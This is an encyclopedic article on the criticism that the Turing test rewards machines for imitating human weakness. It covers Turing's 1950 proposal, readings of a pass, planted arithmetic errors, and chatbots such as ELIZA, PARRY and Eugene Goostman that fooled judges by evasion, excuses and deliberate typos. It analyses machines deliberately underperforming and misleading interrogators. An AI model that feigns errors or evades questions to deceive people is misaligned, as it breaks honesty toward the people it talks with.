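# Criticism of the Turing Test: Imitating Human Weakness and Showing Intelligence

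## What Turing proposed and what the criticism says

The Turing test is a proposed standard for machine intelligence. A person exchanges typed messages with a machine and another human, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if people regularly mistake it for the human. The British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), an article for the philosophy journal *Mind*, and philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it ever since. One long-running complaint is that the test rewards machines for imitating human weaknesses. People forget things, get sums wrong, dodge questions and wander off the subject. A machine that does the same will seem more human, but critics object that seeming human in these ways is no evidence of intelligence.

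### The imitation game

Turing opened with the question "Can machines think?" and almost at once replaced it with a game. He wrote that answering the question from the ordinary meanings of its words would make it a matter for an opinion poll, and later in the article he called it "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

Turing first described the game with only human players. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and must say at the end which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. If the interrogator asks how long X's hair is, a man playing X might reply that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches. The woman's best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Adding that she is the real woman does little good, since the man can type the same thing. Turing then put a machine in the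 man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He proposed to discuss this question instead of "Can machines think?"

Readers have disagreed about whether the machine should pass for a woman or simply for a person. The second view is the usual one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* defends it. The complaint about human weakness applies either way.

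The two hidden parties, whom Turing called witnesses, communicate by teleprinter so that the interrogator cannot judge them by voice or appearance. Turing wanted to separate physical from intellectual capacities sharply, and he saw no reason to penalize a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest. The interrogator can ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, an addition of two five-digit numbers and a chess problem. Witnesses may brag about their strength or heroism as much as they like, and the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration, so the interrogator can judge them only by what they choose to type.

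Turing tried other forms of the game too. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) traces the game to a report he wrote in 1948, in which a weak chess player faces either another weak player or someone working through a chess program by hand, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing added that he had done a rougher version of this himself. In a BBC radio discussion of 1952, he described a jury that questions one hidden party at a time. According to *The Turing Test* (Proudfoot, 2024), he thought jurors afraid of looking foolish might answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

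### The forecast for the year 2000

In his 1950 article, Turing wrote that he believed it would be possible in about fifty years to program a computer to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The computer would need storage for about a billion binary digits, half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to contain. Experimenters now usually report the win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Turing's prediction amounts to a win rate of at least 30%, while blind guessing would give 50%.

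Several accounts nonetheless treat the 70% as the pass mark. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges at a 2014 competition, some people claimed it had passed the Turing test. Turing's text gives this reading little support. His standard is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often when a machine plays as when the game is between a man and a woman. If men fool interrogators in, say, 40% of games, the machine has to match that 40%. The five minutes and the 70% appear eight pages later, where he explains his own beliefs before answering objections. As Proudfoot points out, he never said how long a game should last or how many games a machine should play. In 1952 he also guessed that a machine would need at least another hundred years to pass the unrestricted test. Unless he had changed his mind, that guess fits with his earlier prediction only if a 30% win rate over five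 minutes falls short of a pass.

Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, goes further and treats the 30% as rhetoric. Two sentences after the forecast, Turing predicts that by the end of the century people will speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and Gonçalves reads the 30% as the same expectation put in round numbers. This reading may dismiss the figure too quickly, because Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment, which suggests he meant the numbers to be at least roughly checkable.

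Turing's forecast did not come true on time. Moor (2001), in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, counted it as disconfirmed by the 2000 round of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. Language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue text, have since exceeded it. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reports that interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. That is also above the 50% threshold, so the pass mark now matters less than the harder question of what a pass shows.

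### Judging by behaviour

Turing's test is a behavioural standard that judges intelligence only by what a system does, regardless of what goes on inside it. A driving test works the same way. The examiner watches the candidate drive and decides whether they pass, without any theory of how brains control cars.

Behaviourism is a theory of what the mind is. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block attacks a version of it on which being intelligent is just being disposed to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. One can use the Turing test to judge intelligence and still reject behaviourism, just as a driving examiner may believe that driving skill lies in the nervous system and have no better way to check for it than a drive around town.

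Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, argues that Turing was not a behaviourist, though many readers have taken him for one. The game records the interrogator's reaction, and a behaviourist could have used a set of tasks instead, without the deception or the human rival. In the 1948 report, Turing had also written that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He did accept the behavioural standard, though. In the 1952 discussion, he agreed with his colleague Max Newman that under the test no one may go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method.

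Refuting behaviourism would therefore not refute the test. The criticism about human weakness doesn't depend on any theory of the mind, only on the claim that the test measures badly because the interrogator's verdict responds to the wrong things.

### Four readings of a pass

A test like Turing's can produce a false pass, where a system passes without the intelligence the test should detect, or a false fail, where an intelligent system fails because it does not behave like a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an intelligent machine with moral scruples about lying, which would fail as soon as somebody asked whether it was a machine. Turing anticipated false fails, asking whether a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but "which is very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong and answered only that it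 need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well.

How serious either error is depends on what we take a pass to mean. The most ambitious reading treats the test as a definition, so that being intelligent means being able to pass. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, finds this reading of Turing in the work of the cognitive scientist Robert French and of Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges. A single clear case of either error would refute the definition, so both the criticism and the false fails that Turing himself conceded threaten it. But Turing said on the radio in 1952, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking".

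On a more modest reading, which Proudfoot takes to be Turing's actual position, passing the test is sufficient for intelligence and failing it proves nothing. False fails are then no objection, but false passes are, and the kind of false pass a critic needs depends on the strength of the claim. If a pass is supposed to guarantee intelligence as a matter of logic, an imaginary false pass refutes the claim. Philosophers have supplied one in the look-up table machine, which stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and does no reasoning. If the guarantee is supposed to hold only in the actual world, given what anyone could physically build, a critic has to point to a machine that somebody could build. Feigned weakness is relevant here because a machine doesn't need impossible hardware to produce errors, ignorance, slowness or evasion in order to seem human.

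Even people who accept the logical objection feel some inclination to accept the test. Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* describes two contradictory attitudes that both seem well founded. Philosophers conventionally hold that the test clearly fails as a sufficient condition for intelligence, but if a machine passed a full version of it, refusing to call the machine intelligent would look like mere stubbornness.

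Proudfoot's own interpretation, an unusual member of this second group, compares intelligence to colour. On one theory of colour, a thing is red if it looks red to normal viewers in normal light. Similarly, Proudfoot suggests, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. This leaves much less room for a false pass, because the interrogator's response helps to determine whether the computer thinks. Critics can still object that the interrogator has to decide which witness is human, and a witness can appear human without appearing intelligent.

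In *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976), the philosopher James Moor proposed the third reading, that a pass is good inductive evidence of thinking. He argued that we believe other people think because this explains how they act, and that we could come to know in the same way that a computer thinks. The conclusion stays open to revision. If we learned that a person had been typing the machine's replies, we would withdraw the verdict without giving up the test.

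One false pass, or even several, cannot refute this reading, because any evidence sometimes misleads. The criticism has to show that passes are weak evidence, and a little probability theory makes clear what that involves. Take the odds that a machine is intelligent before it plays. A pass multiplies them by the ratio

P(pass | intelligent) / P(pass | not intelligent).

Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts out 10% confident that a machine is intelligent (odds of 1 to 9), and that intelligent machines pass 60% of the time. If unintelligent machines pass 1% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 60 and raises confidence to about 87%. If feigned weakness lets unintelligent machines pass 30% of the time, a pass only doubles the odds and raises confidence to about 18%. More games would not necessarily help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is right that enough long games against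 skilled opponents can make a lucky pass as improbable as one likes, but repetition alone will not expose a trick that works reliably.

On the last reading, Turing did not intend anyone to run the test. Gonçalves counts four pairings of witnesses in the 1950 article (man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man) and sees this variation as the classic method of a thought experiment, in which one changes the conditions step by step and observes the effect on one's ideas. The details of the test came out of arguments Turing was having in Manchester in 1949. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had dismissed chess as a test because its rules can be spelled out, and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson held that speech distinguishes humans from animals. Turing moved from chess to conversation as a concession to both.

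If that is right, the criticism applies to the contests that people later ran in Turing's name, but not to Turing himself. Proudfoot, answering a similar suggestion from the philosopher Aaron Sloman, objects that Turing repeatedly called his game a test, and also a criterion for thinking. Even if the reading is right, it may not fully answer the criticism. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, accepts that machines now pass and takes this to show that a system can master language from patterns of use without hand-written rules. That treats a pass as evidence, so a critic can still ask what it is evidence of.

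### The argument in steps

Put as an argument, the criticism has four premises and a conclusion. A defender of the test can resist at any of the five.

1. A machine passes when interrogators take it for a human being. *Possible reply:* with almost every subject open to questioning, a machine has to think well to keep that up.
2. Much human behaviour is weak or quirky in ways that have nothing to do with intelligence. *Possible reply:* some of the quirks are by-products of the very processes that make people intelligent.
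3. A machine can copy such behaviour cheaply. *Possible reply:* copying it convincingly, with the right slip at the right moment, takes a good understanding of people.
4. Interrogators treat such behaviour as a sign of humanity. *Possible reply:* that is true of hurried or inexperienced interrogators, and better ones would learn to ignore it.
5. So a machine can pass without having shown intelligence. *Possible reply:* the premises show only that weakness helps, and a machine still has to get through the rest of the conversation.

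The criticism supports only the conclusion that a pass can be poor evidence of intelligence, which is weaker than the claim that unintelligent machines pass. A chess master who wins because the opponent runs out of time may be a brilliant player, but that win is no evidence of it. Similarly, a machine that passes by acting dim may be very capable, and the verdict would then be correct but poorly supported. Showing that a particular machine is unintelligent requires further evidence about that machine.

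The reply to step 5 also points to an unstated premise in the argument about how much of the conversation the weakness replaces. A few typing errors in an hour of sharp discussion would make a machine seem slightly more human without making the discussion less impressive. But if the machine plays an invented character who has an excuse for every question it cannot answer, the interrogator may never see it do anything difficult.

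## Making mistakes on purpose

The idea that a machine might do badly to seem human goes back to Turing. In a sample exchange in his 1950 article, the interrogator asks the witness to add 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721.

Someone adding on paper works from right to left and carries a 1 whenever a column comes to ten or more:

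| Column | Digits to add | Carried in | Total | Write down | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 4 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 6 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 + 7 | 1 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ten-thousands | 3 + 7 | 0 | 10 | 10 | none |

A person who forgets to carry the 1 from the tens column gets 9 + 7 = 16 in the hundreds column and writes 6 instead of 7. If the rest of the addition is correct, the result is 105621, the witness's answer.

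Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, so it could be a misprint, but this is unlikely. There are 54 ways to change one digit of 105721, and only four of them match a forgotten carry (105711, 105621, 104721 and 5721, which has lost its leading 1). A printer who set one wrong digit at random would produce one of those four about 7% of the time. Turing may also have dropped the carry himself while writing the example, so readers, like the interrogator, can't tell from the answer alone whether the mistake was deliberate.

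The same witness declines to write a sonnet ("I never could write poetry") and takes 15 seconds to find mate in one move in a chess problem. Turing doesn't say whether this witness is the person or the machine. If it is the machine, the pauses are also part of the imitation. Elsewhere in the article, he mentions a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds.

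### The reply to the arithmetic objection

Turing wrote early in the article that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. The man cannot avoid this, but a machine can deliberately perform below its ability.

Turing came back to the point when he discussed things that people say machines will never do, such as falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, or making mistakes. He found the complaint about mistakes curious and was tempted to ask whether machines are any the worse for not making them. The most sensible version he could find was that an interrogator could set the witnesses arithmetic problems and catch the machine by its "deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine programmed for the game would not try to get the sums right, but would deliberately make mistakes "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

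An occasional deliberate mistake should be enough to make a machine seem human, provided the interrogator thinks machines hardly ever make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that people get a certain kind of sum wrong one time in 20, and that the interrogator believes a computer would get it wrong one time in 1,000. A single wrong answer then multiplies the odds that the witness is human by 50. Twenty right answers in a row multiply the odds that the witness is the machine by less than three, because a person has about a 36% chance of getting them all right. An interrogator who knows that the machine plants mistakes as often as people make them learns nothing from a wrong answer.

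Turing traced the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes to a confusion between two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning happens when an electrical or mechanical fault makes the machine do something other than what its designers intended. An error of conclusion happens when the machine types something false. Idealised machines never break down, so they cannot make errors of functioning, but they can still make errors of conclusion, for example by typing "0 = 1" over and over.

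A deliberate mistake fits awkwardly into Turing's distinction between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion. By his wording it is an error of conclusion, because the machine typed something false without malfunctioning. But the machine may have worked out the right answer and typed a different one. To judge what a wrong answer shows about a machine's intelligence, we need to know why the machine gave it as well as whether it malfunctioned.

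### Four ways to fall short

Human failings in conversation, and the machine behaviour that resembles them, come in at least four kinds, and they bear on intelligence differently.

- Errors from learning or from rules of thumb. A system generalises from limited experience, or uses a quick method that usually works, and sometimes gets the wrong result. Turing's example is that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.
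- Planted errors. The machine could have given the right answer and gives a wrong one in order to mislead. The 105621 is one of these if a machine typed it.
- Limits of speed and memory. A person needs half a minute for the sum and cannot repeat an earlier part of the conversation word for word. A computer has no such difficulty unless its programmers add a delay or make it withhold what it has stored.
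- Pleading ignorance. The witness says that it can't do the task, as with the sonnet. It makes no false statement about the subject, and the interrogator sees no attempt.

The criticism of the Turing test is weakest for errors that come from learning, because they are by-products of a useful ability, and a machine that makes them may be showing some of what the test is supposed to detect. Limits of speed and memory are mostly facts about the hardware, and adding a delay to imitate them shows nothing about thinking. A machine that claims ignorance can be honest, but the interrogator loses a chance to see it do something hard. Deliberate errors are harder to judge, because making a convincing one may require some understanding of people.

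### Mistakes that come from learning

In February 1947, Turing told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." His lecture was about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was then designing. The sentence has become a familiar quotation and is one of six in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Alan M. Turing*. The King's College archive in Cambridge keeps the typescript as Turing's *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*.

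Turing asked for fair play for machines in reply to an argument from mathematical logic, though out of context his request can sound like advice to build mistakes into them. Logicians, including Turing, had proved that for some kinds of question, every machine must sometimes answer wrongly or not at all. Some people concluded that machines could never match mathematicians. Turing replied that mathematicians also blunder when they try out new methods, and their colleagues let them try again.

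Turing claimed that a machine that is intelligent in his sense will sometimes be wrong. It doesn't follow that a machine that is sometimes wrong is intelligent, or even that its mistakes are evidence of intelligence, since a broken calculator also makes mistakes.

Turing linked error to learning in the last part of his 1950 article, where he proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and then teaching it. He wrote that one result of preparing a machine for the game in this way is that "'human fallibility' is likely to be omitted in a rather natural way", without special coaching. The word "omitted" is puzzling because it implies that a taught machine would not make human mistakes, but his next sentence explains why it would. Turing wrote that learnt processes never give complete certainty of result, because if they did, the machine could not unlearn them.

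The word "omitted" already appears in the original 1950 printing of Turing's article in *Mind*, so no modern copyist introduced it. Jack Copeland, who edited the article for a 2004 collection, takes it to be a printer's error. Changing one letter gives "emitted", which would fit, but this is a guess that can't be checked because Turing's typescript has not survived. Gonçalves keeps the word and reads it as "omitted [from the teaching]", meaning that teachers can leave fallibility out of the lessons because it will come by itself. On either reading, the machine makes mistakes without being taught to.

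Turing then told readers to reconcile this with what he had said on "pp. 24, 25". The article has no such pages, as it runs from 433 to 460. Copeland worked out that these are probably pages of the lost typescript. Another uncorrected cross-reference puts a quotation from Jefferson on page 21 of the typescript, and the passage about deliberate mistakes comes a few pages after that quotation. So Turing himself seems to have noticed the tension between the passage where the machine makes mistakes deliberately and the one where it makes them naturally.

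Teaching a machine would produce some mistakes, though not necessarily the ones people make. A machine that has learnt English by conversation might misuse a word and still add five-digit numbers perfectly, because it has circuits for adding. Turing suggested something similar in a 1952 radio discussion, reprinted in his collected papers, *The Essential Turing* (2004). The philosopher Richard Braithwaite had said that a machine able to learn from experience might need something like emotions, and mentioned tantrums. Turing replied that he had no plans to teach a machine to throw scenes. He thought such effects would probably arise as a by-product of genuine teaching but would differ from the human versions, so a machine facing one of his imitation tests would have to do "quite a bit of acting".

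In the same discussion, Jefferson asked whether a computer was more certain than any person to get its problem right. Turing answered that computers "aren't really infallible at all" and that checking their accuracy was an important part of using them. Sometimes a machine carried out a different calculation from the one its user expected, which he thought one might call a misunderstanding.

### Average or exceptional intelligence

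If Turing expected a good player to make mistakes, the test may be meant to look for them. In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Alexandre Kabbach (2025) argues that the test targets the normal intelligence of most people rather than the exceptional intelligence of a few. On this view, a machine has to make mistakes because ordinary people do.

Kabbach's argument depends on an older meaning of "intelligence". Kabbach traces the everyday sense, in which people have more or less of it, to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who studied inherited genius. Before Galton, writers mostly treated intelligence as a faculty that all human beings share. Descartes thought that even the most dull-witted people could put words together to express their thoughts, and that no animal could. Kabbach places Turing in this older tradition, and Block and Shieber also take the debate to be about whether something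 can think at all, not how clever it is. Kabbach also cites a remark that Turing reportedly made in 1943 at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Turing said he wasn't interested in developing a powerful brain and was after "just a mediocre brain", something like that of AT&T's president.

Kabbach's main example is spelling. English speakers are supposed to spell perfectly but almost never do. Kabbach calls trying to build a machine that spells perfectly "artificial smartness". He reserves the term "artificial intelligence" for trying to build one that spells as people actually do, which he thinks is what Turing had in mind.

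Kabbach concludes that language models such as ChatGPT are unlikely to pass the test because companies train them to be useful, and he asks, "who needs machines that make mistakes?" He accepts that someone could train the same models to make mistakes, but the mistakes would have to be ones that ordinary people make. He considers finding out what those are and collecting suitable data to be a serious scientific problem.

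The prediction is plausible for an assistant answering in its usual way. But written instructions to play a humanlike persona were enough for GPT-4.5 to pass the test, without a special collection of human errors.

The argument also has problems as an account of the test. A joke about a telephone executive in 1943 is weak evidence about an article from 1950, and one of the article's own dialogues fits the argument poorly. In it, Turing imagines a machine defending its choice of words in a sonnet. The machine explains that "a spring day" would not scan and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, and it easily handles a question about Christmas and Dickens's Mr Pickwick. Few average people would do as well. More importantly, if intelligence is a faculty that all people share, then perfect spellers and poor spellers both have it, and the poor speller's mistakes are no evidence of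 it. Kabbach can explain why a machine would need to make typical mistakes to pass, but this doesn't make passing better evidence of thought. If he is right, the critics are right that interrogators reward a machine for being typical.

### Whether Turing barred machines built to fool

Gonçalves defends Turing on different grounds. He holds that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. Its human fallibility was supposed to emerge from learning, without trickery. Otherwise, he writes, the experimenter would be like a physicist who has to check for sabotage before running an experiment. This condition would exclude programs like Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s. It would presumably also exclude a model trained on the collection of typical human errors that Kabbach imagines, since such training looks very much like engineering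 the model to pass.

His evidence is the passage on fallibility and a remark from a talk of about 1951. Turing was discussing how a teacher might speed up a machine's learning by choosing its experiences. He warned that the teacher could easily choose them so that the machine grew into a form fixed in advance, which he called "a gross form of cheating", nearly as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

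This shows that Turing disliked sham learning, where the machine's apparent cleverness really belongs to its teacher. It doesn't show that he banned deception, and several passages suggest that he didn't. In his answer to the arithmetic objection, the machine that makes deliberate mistakes is one "programmed for playing the game", a clear case of engineering a machine to pass. He at first wanted to allow machines built with any engineering technique, then limited the field to digital computers, but he set no condition about the builders' purpose. He also estimated that about sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits of program a day for fifty years, might produce a machine that could play. Their total output would be roughly a billion digits, the storage he thought the game would need. He turned to teaching because he wanted a quicker method, not because he thought direct programming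 would break the rules. In 1952 he said that the machine has to "try and pretend to be a man".

Gonçalves is right about what Turing hoped for but probably wrong about what Turing allowed. If organisers adopted the rule anyway, they would have to inspect how each machine was built before letting it compete, which Newman took the test to forbid. A pass would then count as evidence partly because of what the organisers knew about the machine's history. The test would no longer rely on behaviour alone, though it may well be a better test.

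### Does feigning a mistake take intelligence?

Defenders of the test can argue that planted errors do not weaken it, because a machine must know both the right answer and how people go wrong to make a convincing human mistake. If so, the wrong answer itself shows intelligence. Turing gives this some support. He remarked that a mechanical fault might give the machine away by leading it to pick the wrong kind of mistake, so he evidently thought that a machine could choose its mistakes well or badly.

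The forgotten carry is a good example for the defence. An ordinary computer adds in binary and never carries a decimal 1 from the tens to the hundreds. To produce 105621 on purpose, it has to work through the sum in decimal as a schoolchild would, find a column that receives a carry, leave that carry out, and get everything else right, including the carry from the hundreds to the thousands. A machine that changed a digit at random would usually give an answer that no forgotten carry could explain, and an interrogator who checked the working would have reason to be suspicious.

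A programmer can make a machine produce humanlike mistakes in addition with about a dozen lines of code. The program adds in columns, picks at random one of the columns that receives a carry, and ignores the carry. It produces these wrong sums without understanding anything about people, because the programmer understood how people go wrong and put the result into the machine. This resembles the cheating that Turing complained of. In the 1952 discussion, Newman made a related point. Jefferson wanted a machine that could dislike its program and refuse to run it. Newman answered that anybody could write a routine that printed "I don't like your programme", but that Jefferson would rightly regard it as a childish trick.

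Some human failings are easy to imitate. A program can swap neighbouring letters in every fortieth word, as some early chatbots did, without any information about what the words mean. Delays are nearly as easy, although a careful designer would make them longer for harder questions, as Turing did when he gave an addition problem 30 seconds and a chess problem 15. Misspellings require a list of common errors, because people write "definately" much more often than "dxfinitely". Pleading ignorance is easiest of all, because the machine doesn't need to have the answer.

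The defence of the test is much stronger when the programmer could not have anticipated the question. Suppose the interrogator asks for the capital of Australia. A person who gets this wrong will probably say Sydney, because it is the biggest and best-known city, and will hardly ever say Oslo. A list of popular misconceptions would cover that example, but no list will cover a question about the plot of a story that the interrogator made up two minutes earlier. To misremember that story as a person would, the machine has to follow it and judge which details people tend to forget.

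Follow-up questions make feigning harder in the same way. If the interrogator says that 105621 looks wrong and asks the witness to redo the sum, a person will add 7 and 4, work along to the hundreds column and probably notice the 1 they forgot to carry. The dozen-line program can't do this. A machine that can talk through the sum, find the mistake it planted and show mild embarrassment is considerably more impressive than one that can only add.

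Without such questions, the interrogator has only the number to go on. A careless person, a machine with a subtle grasp of human error and the dozen-line program could all type 105621 after 30 seconds. The wrong sum may count in favour of a human witness, but it does not show which of the two machines is playing. Even where feigning does take intelligence, then, the interrogator has to find further evidence of it in the rest of the conversation.

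## Early chatbots that passed by evasion and excuses

From the 1960s onwards, programmers wrote chatbots that gave interrogators little further evidence to find. The chatbots understood almost nothing people typed, and the programmers hid this by giving them characters whose normal behaviour would explain it. People then attributed strange replies to the character.

### ELIZA, the therapist

The best known of these programs is ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT. The program scans each sentence for keywords and picks the one ranked highest in its script (Weizenbaum, 1966). Each keyword comes with templates that split the sentence into pieces and rules that insert some of those pieces into a stock phrase.

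In one of his examples, someone types "It seems that you hate me". The template finds "you" and a later "me" and keeps the words between them. The rule then drops the opening words, swaps the pronouns and prints "What makes you think I hate you". The program would treat any other word in place of "hate" the same way, because it doesn't use the word's meaning. When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints an all-purpose remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

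Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the part of a psychotherapist who hands patients' statements back to them as questions. Anyone who talked like that at a dinner party would soon seem odd, but he chose the role because a psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one party can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose, and it doesn't occur to them that the psychiatrist might not know what a boat is. The role also saved work, since the program needed no stored facts about boats or anything else.

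A year later, Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, wrote that a principal aim of the therapist script was to keep the conversation going, even if the program had to conceal its misunderstandings. This depended on users' cooperation. He told them to imagine that they had a problem and were discussing it with a psychiatrist, and the replies got much worse when anyone stepped out of that role. He also noticed that people explain away odd replies, and may even think better of their conversation partner for them, but that the whole impression can collapse once the explanations become too many or contradict each other.

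ELIZA did not pass a Turing test in those years, because nobody was trying to tell it from a person. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) describes it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and its users knew they were typing to a computer. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for a long time and still asked him to leave the room while she used it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, the experience made Weizenbaum question Turing's idea that convincing conversation is a sign of intelligence. (Researchers now enter ELIZA in imitation games as a baseline.)

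### PARRY, the paranoid patient

At Stanford, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby asked experts to tell real patients from his program PARRY, which simulated a man with paranoid beliefs. PARRY sorted each message by intent, as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, and then adjusted three numbers labelled fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger, and a threat raised fear. PARRY then picked a reply from lists its programmers had written. When anger was high, for example, it might print "Do you know what you are doing?"

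PARRY often recognised nothing in a message. It then asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the current topic or introduced a new one. A suspicious person might do any of these things, so the interviewer could not tell whether a reply was a symptom of paranoia or a failure to process the sentence.

Colby and Hilf's *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...* (1972) describes a test in which eight psychiatrists each interviewed one real patient and the program PARRY by teletype, without knowing that a computer was involved. Colby and Hilf then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one of each pair came from a program, and asked them to identify it. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 wrong. Colby and Hilf also sent transcripts to 100 members of a computing society, in case psychiatrists were bad at spotting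 programs. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 wrong.

Both results are close to chance, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. With 41 answers, the psychiatrists' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to about two-thirds. More importantly, the judges only read transcripts. Colby and Hilf had deliberately not told the interviewers that a machine was involved, so that they would have no reason to ask questions that might expose it. Colby and Hilf admitted that the program would fail if expert judges conducted the interviews themselves.

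The published sample transcripts suggest why. The real patient told a coherent story about the Hell's Angels wanting him dead, and stuck to it when the doctor asked follow-up questions. When asked how it liked the hospital, PARRY replied that it didn't communicate much with others.

Weizenbaum answered in 1974 with a parody, announcing a model of infantile autism that responded exactly as he said such patients do, "not at all", and pointing out that a plain typewriter could run it. The picture of autism is crude, but the parody does show the flaw, which is that a machine that cannot answer properly will imitate well any condition that includes not answering properly.

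### The Loebner Prize and "artificial stupidity"

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, paid for the prize at what its organisers billed as the first real Turing test, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Shieber (1994), a referee at the event, gives a good account in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. Ten judges, recruited through a newspaper job advertisement and chosen for having no special knowledge of computers, typed to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. Each program or person had a single topic, and the judges had to stick to it and could not use "trickery or guile". Each judge ranked all eight from least to most human and marked where they thought the machines ended and the people began.

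On average, the judges ranked both people above all six programs. But five of the ten judges classified the winning program, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, as human. The judges classified the other five programs as human only three times in total.

Weintraub had entered his program under the topic "whimsical conversation". Shieber noted that this is a style, not a topic, and that it made the program almost impossible to fault, since a reply that made no sense could pass for whimsy. He called this strategy "PARRY's finesse". When Discover (1992) asked the program how it felt to win, it asked whether the interviewer preferred "wine, women, or song". Robert Epstein, the psychologist who ran the contest, told the magazine that people put up with nonsense from wise men, poets and the mentally ill and still accept them as human. Shieber also asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program.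 Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later and, when Shieber objected, repeating the same question several times, but both methods would have broken the contest's rules.

The winner also made typing errors, such as "pre] fer" and "IO re" in one reply. Shieber listed the insertion of random typing errors among the cheap tricks that the contest rewarded. In 1992 *The Economist* ran an editorial on the subject titled "Artificial Stupidity", and asked who needs a computer that can't type. The phrase now covers any deliberate worsening of a program's performance, including the weakening of computer opponents in video games so that players can win. Salon (2003) used it for readers' letters about the prize, in which one reader argued that expert judges should beat programs of this type within a few sentences.

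"Artificial stupidity" describes the program's typing errors well but most of its conversation badly. A computer can easily print "prefer" correctly, so the misspelling was deliberate. The non sequiturs were the best the program could do, and Weintraub only had to find a label that made them look intended. The deliberate and real errors probably made each other more convincing. The reply that misspells "prefer" also ends with "aren't i?", a real mistake caused by swapping pronouns mechanically, which looks like one more slip in a message full of them.

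According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, contest organisers later controlled typing speed so that programs would not give themselves away by typing too fast for a human. The 1998 winner posed as a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and asking for help online.

### Eugene Goostman, aged 13

Eugene Goostman, the program that some people said had passed the Turing test in 2014, claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. The organisers announced the pass in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), after a series of games at the Royal Society in London. In each five-minute game, a judge typed to a person and a program at the same time. Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges* (2015) reports that judges failed to identify Eugene as a machine in 10 of 30 conversations. The organisers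 counted answers of "unsure" in the machine's favour, so judges may have taken it for a boy in fewer than 10.

The published excerpts are mostly evasion. When a judge asked about the weather, the program replied that they should get on with their conversation, and then that talking about the weather was a waste of time. It also refused to give its qualifications when asked. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who ran the event, credited the program's success to taking control of the conversation, changing the subject and making occasional spelling mistakes.

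In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published his own conversation with the chatbot. He has long bet that a machine will pass by 2029, so he had an interest in the claim being true. When he asked for two plus two, the program answered 4 and added some abuse about robots. He then asked how many marbles would be in a bowl that held two if he added two more. The program answered "Not too many", said it had forgotten the exact number, and complained that he still hadn't told it where he lived. Several questions later, after he had told it, he asked about three boxes with two marbles in each and got the same excuse nearly word for word.

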